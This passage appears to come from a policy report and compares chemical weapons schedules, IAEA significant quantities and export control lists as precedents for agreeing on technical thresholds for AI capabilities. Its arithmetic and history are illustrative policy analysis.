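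In 1989 the draft treaty still sorted chemicals into "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful", partly by measured toxicity. That year Sweden proposed considering the definitions together with the rules for industry. Negotiators then moved the lists of chemicals, and the guidelines for updating them, from the main text to an annex. The final definition dropped the three toxicity grades.

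States also had to decide how to handle factories that normally made unlisted chemicals but could switch to making weapons. They considered a fourth schedule and a list of suspicious production processes, but chose the broad tonnage limits in the last two rows of the table, which don't require anyone to judge which unlisted chemicals are dangerous.

Industry's help was essential because private companies owned most of the plants. The talks had stuck on technical problems, including how to separate chemicals relevant to weapons from those in ordinary industrial use, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, a commentary on an export control group. Producers had also been divided over letting inspectors in. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged their support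 for a ban at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. Kenyon adds that industry leaders also did not want the public to associate them with chemical weapons. In return for their support, producers got strong protection for trade secrets. For example, a Schedule 3 plant reports its output only within a wide range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

The same month, in Wyoming, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. At the end of the Cold War the Soviet Union had 40,000 tonnes and the United States 29,000. Neither deal settled which chemicals belonged on the schedules, and the 1990 agreement never entered into force. But the deals showed other governments that the two main owners of chemical weapons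 were prepared to give them up and let foreigners check.

Some parts of the definition remained political to the end. The United States wanted to keep using herbicides around its bases and riot control agents in operations such as rescuing aircrew. The treaty forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare but allows police to use them, and it mentions herbicides only in the preamble. Delegates finished the text in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in January 1993.

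The Chemical Weapons Convention has 27 pages of articles and 76 of annexes. In its first two years, the OPCW added another 250 pages of decisions on how to interpret and implement it. The United States had still not declared its civilian chemical industry, so inspectors could not visit American plants, and companies elsewhere grew less willing to accept inspections.

### How the lists change

Amending the main articles, including the definition of a chemical weapon, requires a majority of all member states to vote in favour and none to vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The lists of chemicals are easier to change. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of members, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change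 is approved. It normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies members of the approval, so even an uncontested change can take almost a year.

States did not change the schedules for more than 22 years after the treaty took effect. They acted after a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not on any schedule. It already counted as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but governments did not have to declare laboratories that made it.

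| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose additions to Schedule 1 |
| November 2018 | Russia makes a proposal of its own |
| January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all member states adopts both proposals |
| 7 June 2020 | Four new entries take effect |

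The change came 27 months after the poisoning, even though both sides of the dispute wanted to extend the list. The OPCW attributed the decisions to "an evolving threat from chemical weapons and their recent use", according to China Daily. The criterion had covered these substances from the beginning, so they were already banned, but the delay left a gap in declarations and inspections.

### The biological treaty, which has no lists

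The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, and the chemical negotiators later built on that wording. Unlike the chemical treaty, the biological convention has no schedules, declaration limits or inspectors.

Kenyon attributes this partly to governments' belief, since abandoned, that such a ban could work without elaborate verification. Bernauer adds that armies at the time saw little use for biological weapons because their battlefield effects were so hard to predict. Chemical weapons had proved effective in war, so the United States and Britain in particular would not give them up without verification.

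The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty and then ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. The purpose clause made the programme illegal but gave other governments no routine way to discover it. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added lists of agents, declarations and visits to sites. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets.

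American officials had a reasonable technical point. A biological weapons programme can grow what it needs from a tiny sample, so a limit in tonnes or even grams is much less useful for judging a biological laboratory than a chemical plant. At a chemical plant, inspectors can compare the quantity they measure with the owner's stated purpose.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

Governments could likewise separate what they ban from what they monitor in AI. In the earlier invented example, governments A and B disagree about whether a developer may release a model that takes over a company's network in 70 of 100 attempts. They might still agree that the developer must declare any model that succeeds in five of 100 attempts and admit outside testers once it succeeds in 50. Agreeing to these rules would not commit them to banning anything. Compute thresholds that regulators use as a first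 filter already work somewhat like the tonnage limits.

The schedules also suggest that governments can start without a perfect general description. When ministers in Seoul worried about models that could "meaningfully assist" a weapon-maker, their wording was hardly vaguer than the guidelines for Schedule 2. They still lacked a list of specific tests and scores that two laboratories could apply in the same way, even if nobody could fully justify each number.

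The ban by purpose is much harder to transfer to AI. A chemical company usually knows what a tonne of precursor is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model releases it to users with many different aims. An inspector also cannot check whether the amount fits the purpose, because a model needs much the same skill to find software flaws for a defender as for an attacker. The criterion also misses loss of control, since a model that escapes its developer's control could cause harm that nobody intended.

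AI can also change faster than a treaty list. Test results can change completely from one model to the next, as Zero Energy showed, while an uncontested addition to the schedules can take almost a year. Governments could partly avoid this problem by listing abilities instead of named models, just as one Schedule 1 entry covers a whole family of chemicals. But they would have to replace the tests as models improved, or every new model would pass and inspectors could no longer use the list to decide where to look.

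## How did nuclear inspectors turn a danger into a number?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. It plans its checks using a number called the significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Like the tonnage limits for chemical plants, this number helps inspectors decide where and how hard to look, and a government can break the law with much less material. Experts proposed it in 1977 as a provisional goal. Critics have attacked it for decades, but the IAEA still uses it.

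### What inspectors have to detect

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. Under the model agreement for these checks, their objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The risk of early detection should also deter governments from trying.

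The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to find a weapon or prove what a government intended. The definition has no minimum amount, so a government that diverted a single kilogram of plutonium for a bomb would violate its safeguards agreement.

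### Quantities and deadlines

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is larger than a critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction, because it includes the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing.

A bomb-maker needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. To make a bomb, a government with less enriched uranium would have to enrich it further or use it in a reactor to make plutonium.

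| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused fuel or other compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

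The uranium figures include only uranium-235. A tonne and a half of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent contains 75 kilograms of it, which is one significant quantity.

The third column gives the conversion time, the time a government would need to turn the material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the government has already built its workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every other part of the weapon. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimates that the Los Alamos laboratory made the last of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less, and so considers the shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, reasonable.

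The IAEA bases its deadlines roughly on the conversion times and uses the deadlines to decide how often to inspect. The table's deadlines come from the glossary's 2001 edition, as Cochran quotes it. The IAEA may allow longer ones in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear work. Cochran found the one-month deadline puzzling, because a government that started with metal could finish its bomb parts weeks before inspectors had to notice anything missing. A month is also too short for diplomacy, since IAEA staff would have to write a report and the agency's board would have to take the matter to the UN Security Council.

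### Who chose the numbers

The model agreement did not define "significant" or "timely". The IAEA asked a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to define them. The panel worked on this for several years and submitted estimates in 1977. It described its figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements.

In the early 1980s, the IAEA traced the figures of 8 and 25 kilograms to a 1967 UN report on the effects of nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to play a part in choosing them.

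*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a declassified American paper, describes a State Department cable of October 1977 that proposed 8, 25 and 75 kilograms, the same figures the IAEA uses today. Officials had not based their criteria on a formal study or rigorously checked them for consistency. They would have accepted 100 kilograms instead of 75 for low-enriched uranium. They preferred to count uranium as highly enriched from 10 per cent, but would accept 20. The cable went out too late for the panel's September meeting, so the matching figures do not prove that the panel copied the American proposal.

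Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had not cleared the cable, worried that governments might read the quantities as amounts they could divert without objection. They also doubted that inspectors could detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium in any country with a reprocessing plant (which extracts plutonium from used fuel) that could handle 100 tonnes or more a year.

The treaty was already in force when the experts chose their figures for the significant quantity, and binding agreements gave inspectors access to the plants. The significant quantity is therefore not an example of governments agreeing on a definition without law. The glossary has no legal status, as the IAEA notes in its foreword. The experts could leave their numbers rough and provisional because a government's duty not to divert material did not depend on them.

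### A threshold finer than the measurement

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The error could be as large as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If the plant's books show 8 kilograms missing at the end of the year, nobody can tell from the measurements alone whether someone has taken enough for a bomb or the instruments were slightly off.

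The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. They aim for about a 95 per cent chance of noticing a real loss and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If 80 kilograms is the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, they have to set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kilograms, to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent. For a real loss to set off that alarm 95 per cent of the time, it has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect, E, is therefore:

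E = 3.29 × σ × A = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

Here σ is the measurement error as a fraction, and A is the amount of plutonium the plant handles between full stocktakings. The result is almost 33 significant quantities. A diversion of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if nothing were diverted.

The example is close to a real plant, Rokkasho in Japan, which can process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the smallest detectable loss there was 246 kilograms (reported in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

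More frequent stocktaking helps, but the operator has to stop the plant and clean out its equipment each time. The IAEA thought four times a year was the practical limit and expected most operators to resist more than one or two. With four stocktakes a year, the smallest detectable loss in the example would fall to about 66 kilograms a quarter, which is still more than eight significant quantities.

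Inspectors cannot verify a threshold by measurement alone if it is smaller than their measurement error. The IAEA therefore treated the significant quantity as a general target and set a separate, achievable goal for each plant. In the early 1980s, its goal at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium was as high as five significant quantities. At a typical research reactor, inspectors can count the separate pieces of fuel, so the goal was to notice one missing piece. Each piece contained at most 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, a small fraction of the 25 kilograms in the table.

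### What inspectors add to the measurements

Where measurement falls short, inspectors also watch the material. They put seals on containers that nobody is using, and their automatic cameras photograph storage ponds at short intervals. At some larger plants, the IAEA has required inspectors to be present continuously to follow the material through the process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes similar monitoring for AI chips, adds satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear material that reveal what a plant has really been making. It credits this combination with exposing secret nuclear work in Iran.

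In the early 1980s, the IAEA could calculate the chance that its accounting would catch a loss of nuclear material. Cameras and seals also made diversion harder, but the agency had no satisfactory way to calculate how much they added to the chance of catching a loss. Its overall confidence in a plant therefore rested partly on judgement.

A dispute at a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, shows how difficult the judgement can be. By 1994 the factory could not fully account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium, which seemed to have stuck to the inside of its equipment. Instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and remove the plutonium. The operator resisted until a pressure group publicised the discrepancy. According to Lyman,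 the operator then spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, and by November 1996 the unexplained amount was below 10 kilograms.

### Is eight kilograms too much?

The best-known criticism of the quantities came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Cochran and Paine (1995) argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium* that the IAEA should cut them roughly eightfold, from 8 kilograms to 1 for plutonium and from 25 to 3 for highly enriched uranium.

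The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same 1945 design with only 3 kilograms would still produce an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes, enough to cause severe blast damage across some 40 city blocks. They estimated that a highly skilled designer could get the same result from 1 kilogram. American scientists had tested bombs with only 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium in 1951, and much of the knowledge had since become public. Safeguards also cover industrially advanced countries such as Japan and Germany, so Cochran and Paine thought the IAEA should assume that a bomb-maker would be competent.

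They showed what the change would mean with an invented fuel factory in which 15 kilograms of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment. If the operator can measure that residue to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, the uncertainty takes about five years to become alarming. With a quantity of 1 kilogram, inspectors would have to demand a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

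The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that member states set the benchmarks. He said lower ones could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. In a formal reply, which Cochran and Paine reprint, the head of safeguards wrote that the IAEA had reviewed the values repeatedly and had not found enough reason to change them, given the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so their protection does not begin only at 8 kilograms.

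Outside experts disagreed about what the IAEA's threshold should be. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested at most 4 kilograms. Carson Mark, who had headed weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could make a bomb with less material than the IAEA assumed, and thought a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake".

Cochran and Paine have the better argument about what "cannot be excluded" means. If a competent state can make a bomb from 3 kilograms, the possibility of a bomb cannot be excluded at that amount. The IAEA's answer is more convincing as an account of what it has the resources to check. Lowering the significant quantity would also do little by itself at the largest plants. In the eight-tonne example, inspectors could still reliably detect only losses above about 263 kilograms.

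The disputed number has still been useful because inspectors, operators and critics all count in the same unit. Even Lyman, who considers the IAEA's detection goals too lax, uses significant quantities to measure the failures of safeguards. The IAEA can use the number to plan inspections, and governments can see how far a plant falls short of the goal. Without a figure like this, the IAEA would have found it harder to explain why an uncertainty of 10 kilograms in Tokaimura justified cutting equipment open.

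### What an "IAEA for AI" would count

The nuclear comparison is common in writing about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from it. An international AI institution of the kind the September 2026 appeal mentions would first need something to count in place of kilograms.

Computing power is the obvious candidate for a similar measure in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that frontier AI depends on large, visible data centres and on chips from very few suppliers. For many steps in making these chips, only one to three companies can do the work, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, also thinks the comparison between computing and nuclear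 material is better than many people believe. A compute threshold would work much like a significant quantity, because inspectors would measure an ingredient instead of the danger itself.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, however, that governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same dangerous capabilities, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Cochran and Paine made a similar complaint about plutonium, since better designers need less of it. But the IAEA could keep its figure for more than 45 years and still find it useful, whereas a compute threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year if left unchanged.

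Other critics doubt that AI has a natural point for drawing a line. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, while that of nuclear weapons is binary. This is only partly right about plutonium, because a little more of it makes a somewhat bigger explosion, and the IAEA had to choose a point on that scale. But its experts had one event in mind, a country's first bomb. Governments would have to choose a comparable event for AI, such as a model taking over a company's network unaided.

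They could then count successful attempts at that event instead of measuring computing power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, and that checking a capability takes an inspector as capable as the system being inspected. This objection is too strong when a model succeeds. In the Zero Energy test, the British institute only had to see whether the models had recovered the administrator's password. The objection is more serious when a model fails, because the testers may not have been skilled enough to draw out what it can do.

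Governments that chose a test score as their threshold would face a milder form of the reprocessing plant's problem, because chance affects every score. If one government wanted the threshold at 50 per cent and another at 52, they would be arguing over a difference too small to detect in a hundred runs.

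## How do export control groups agree on technical limits without a treaty?

Since the 1970s, groups of supplier countries have agreed on detailed technical limits for exports that could help someone build weapons. The four main groups are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional weapons and dual-use technology, which is civilian technology with military uses). The members of each group agree on a control list of goods and technologies whose export needs a licence. These lists are the closest precedent for what the AI summits promised, because the governments use the same exact definitions even though no treaty obliges them to.

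### How a list becomes law

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* describes four groups that all rest on informal agreements, meet regularly, exchange information and take every decision by consensus. One member proposes an entry, specialists from the others argue over the wording, and the entry joins the list once nobody objects. Each government then writes it into its regulations, and its own officials decide on each licence application.

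A company that exports a listed item without a licence can face prosecution at home, but a government that ignores the list breaks only a promise to the other members.

| Group | Began | What it lists | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use goods | Member | Member | Outside |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Weapon ingredients, pathogens, toxins and production equipment | Outside | Outside | Member |
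| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Member | Outside | Member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons and dual-use technology | Member | Outside | Member |

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most EU countries belong to all four export control groups. Wassenaar covers the broadest range of subjects. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the start of talks on a successor to November 1993 and the agreement to December 1995. Russia, a former target of COCOM, joined the new group and gained a veto over its control list.

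### Missiles: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The G7 countries began the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They took 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a range that would matter in a war between close neighbours.

A missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres belongs to Category I. Members promise to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to such exports, in the words of an early edition of the *MTCR Handbook*. Category II includes systems that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, along with many components. Members have more discretion over Category II exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

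A seller might try to stay out of Category I by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a short range. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) deals with this by making governments consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. Take an invented missile that weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, carries 4,000 kilograms of fuel and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. If it loses 1,000 metres per second to gravity and air resistance, its final speed and approximate range are:

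v = 2,300 × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone) − 1,000

range = v² ÷ 9.81

With an 800-kilogram payload, the missile weighs 5,800 kilograms at launch and 1,800 when the fuel is gone. It reaches about 1,690 metres per second and flies 292 kilometres, just under the limit. If the buyer fits a 500-kilogram warhead instead, the missile weighs 5,500 kilograms at launch and 1,500 without fuel, reaches about 1,990 metres per second, and flies 403 kilometres. It is therefore in Category I, regardless of its advertised range.

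The annex also fixes the conditions for calculating range. Officials must assume full fuel tanks, the trajectory that maximizes range and no wind, and must disregard outside restrictions such as the reach of a data link. For AI, the counterpart would be a test with safeguards off and a thorough attempt to draw out the model's abilities. The MTCR's members have thus agreed on a level of ability and the conditions for measuring it, two of the things governments have not agreed on for AI.

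Group members still disagree about what should follow from the limits. After failing to persuade the others to relax the rules for slower drones, the United States announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which no treaty prohibited.

### Microbes, fermenters and reactor parts

Australia convened the first meeting of the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies through ordinary trade. Export rules differed between countries, so a buyer refused by one government could try another. The group's members removed those differences by adopting the same lists of controlled exports.

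They did this for equipment as well as chemicals. A fermenter, for example, needs an export licence if it holds at least 20 litres and meets certain other technical conditions. The members also list dangerous pathogens and toxins, although the Biological Weapons Convention still has no such list. Agreeing on these controls was easier than writing the failed protocol to that treaty, because like-minded governments only had to agree on which exports to check and didn't have to admit inspectors.

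The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards, but it doesn't list the equipment. Nuclear suppliers began meeting in 1971 as the Zangger Committee to work out what the phrase covered. They called the result a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement.

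In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps its own trigger list. In 1992 its members added a second list for dual-use goods, after inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret nuclear programme with equipment that no trigger list covered.

### The computer limit that kept moving

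Governments restrict exports of powerful computers partly because weapons designers use them for simulations. In the 1990s officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The United States sorted countries into tiers, and companies could ship a machine without an individual licence if its power was below the limit for the buyer's tier. Tier 2 covered countries of moderate concern, and Tier 3 included China, Russia and India.

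| US rule | Change |
|---|---|
| August 1999 | Tier 2 rises from 10,000 to 20,000 MTOPS; Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| March 2000 | Tier 2 rises to 33,000; Tier 3 to 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| October 2000 | A single Tier 3 limit of 28,000 for civilian and military buyers |
| December 2003 | The limit rises from 28,000 to 190,000 for all but embargoed or sanctioned countries |
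| April 2006 | A new unit replaces MTOPS, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The first change appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The second came seven months later in the bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which cites technological progress in the computer industry as the reason. The December 2003 increase put into US law a decision Wassenaar's members had made a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 had grown 27-fold in 52 months, doubling about every 11 months.

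*Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a rule published in the Federal Register that October, justified 28,000 MTOPS as "a realistic and enforceable control level" because companies were already selling such machines widely, though the computers were no less useful to weapons designers than before. Officials also dropped a distinction based on whether a system had four or eight processors, since buyers anywhere could get the parts to upgrade from four to eight. Like the IAEA's significant quantity, the limit depended on what governments could check as well as on what was dangerous.

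The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports that industry thought the restrictions on computer exports hurt only American business and that MTOPS, the performance measure they used, had fallen behind the technology. Other critics complained that the government kept raising the limits without properly explaining the effect on national security.

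In December 2005, Wassenaar's members agreed on a new measure of computer performance, called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it for the United States. The measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. Officials multiply each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (a type suited to large scientific calculations) and by 0.3 if it isn't, then add up the results.

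Suppose a computer has 500 ordinary processors, each capable of 5 billion of these calculations a second. Its peak is 2.5 teraflops (trillion calculations a second), which counts as 0.75 weighted teraflops (0.3 × 2.5). That is the limit President George W. Bush reported to Congress in a letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reproduced as *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*. With vector processors, the same peak would count as 2.25 weighted teraflops, three times the limit.

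Even with the new unit, Wassenaar's members raised the limit again in December 2009, and the US president did not send Congress the required report on the change until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The unit is also a poor measure of computing power for AI, because it doesn't count calculations with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which developers mainly use to train models.

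The spread of hardware would likewise push governments to raise a compute threshold for AI models, while more efficient training would give them reason to lower it.

### "Intrusion software"

In 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to define a dangerous kind of software by what it does. After the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had used Western surveillance tools against dissidents. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* traces the 2013 control to pressure from human rights groups and to the British and French governments.

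The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or change data or make the device run instructions from an outside source. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

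Security researchers saw that the definition could cover their own work. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in a phone and writes a short program that uses it to get past the phone's protections. She sends the program and an explanation to the manufacturer in California so it can fix the flaw. Under a broad reading of the definition, she is exporting technology for developing intrusion software and needs a licence, even though waiting for one leaves everyone who owns the phone exposed.

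When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the intrusion software controls in 2015, the security industry protested. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* reports that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker dropped the plan for the time being in a letter of 1 March 2016. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who joined the renegotiation, wrote in The Hill that every other Wassenaar member had already changed its national rules.

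The members took four years to correct the problem. In December 2017 they agreed that the technology controls "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", as quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017), and defined both terms. These changes allowed the German researcher to write to California without a licence.

The members corrected the definition by exempting certain purposes, because the technical description applied equally well to software used by attackers and defenders. A threshold for AI models that can break into networks would have the same problem, since a test score doesn't show who will use the model.

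### When one member can block the list

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the consensus rule has made Wassenaar's list hard to update. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that the group has failed to adopt several major proposals since then. Its members cannot expel Russia because they have no procedure for it and Russia would not vote for its own removal. According to an analysis quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2024), Russia values its seat partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its interests.

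Other members then adopted matching controls without a group decision. SIPRI describes Wassenaar as the forum where governments discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before adopting them nationally or through the EU. So the meetings helped them agree on common wording, even when Russia could keep that wording off the official list.

Quantum computers are the clearest example. One by one, several governments adopted the same capability threshold for controlling them, which starts at 34 working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with an error rate of at most one in 10,000 for a standard operation. The controls also cover machines with higher error rates if they have more qubits. Like the missile limit, the threshold uses two quantities that trade off against each other.

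The United States added an incentive for other governments to copy its definitions by offering them easier trade in return. On 6 September 2024 it announced a licence exception covering 24 technologies for countries with equivalent controls, as CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains. Eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, had introduced or announced similar controls.

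Wassenaar's members can still agree on some controls, and they use the group to coordinate on others. In September 2026 the EU updated its control list to match decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had taken in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) adds that the update also contains extra commitments that EU members accepted within Wassenaar. Some descriptions of the group's condition therefore go too far. The German institute SWP wrote of a "freeze", and The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* summarises an analysis that traces new quantum export controls to a "collapse of consensus".

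### Model weights

The United States alone imposed the first export control on AI models themselves. In January 2025 it added model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to its national control list as item 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted any model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one, so the limit would have risen automatically as open models grew.

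That design avoided some of the trouble with MTOPS, since officials would not have needed a new rule each time the technology spread. But as with any compute threshold, a very capable model trained with computation just under the limit would not have needed a licence.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole rule, which also restricted chip exports worldwide. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the administration said the rule would harm American innovation and relations with other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that the government had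 never enforced it, so nobody knows how well the limit on model weights would have worked.

The lack of a control list entry for model weights mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials instead used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt that this was lawful: a user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never receives the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train a copy. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and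 Mythos 5* (2026).

The June letter named two models and cited military-intelligence uses without saying which of those uses the models made possible. Even with a flawed list, a company can work out in advance whether its product is on it, but nobody could have used the letter to predict which model would be named next.

China proposed its own list on 16 October 2026. The draft in the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters. Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register before they sell such technology abroad or license it to a foreign user. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry was worried about AI that generates and mutates malicious code to attack critical systems.

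The Chinese draft and the American measures differ on what counts as an export. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China would control the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The June letter restricted that kind of access.

However, China exempts technology that is already in the public domain, and the American weights rule did not apply to open models. Control lists have long included such exceptions, partly to protect ordinary science. This is a large exception for AI because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

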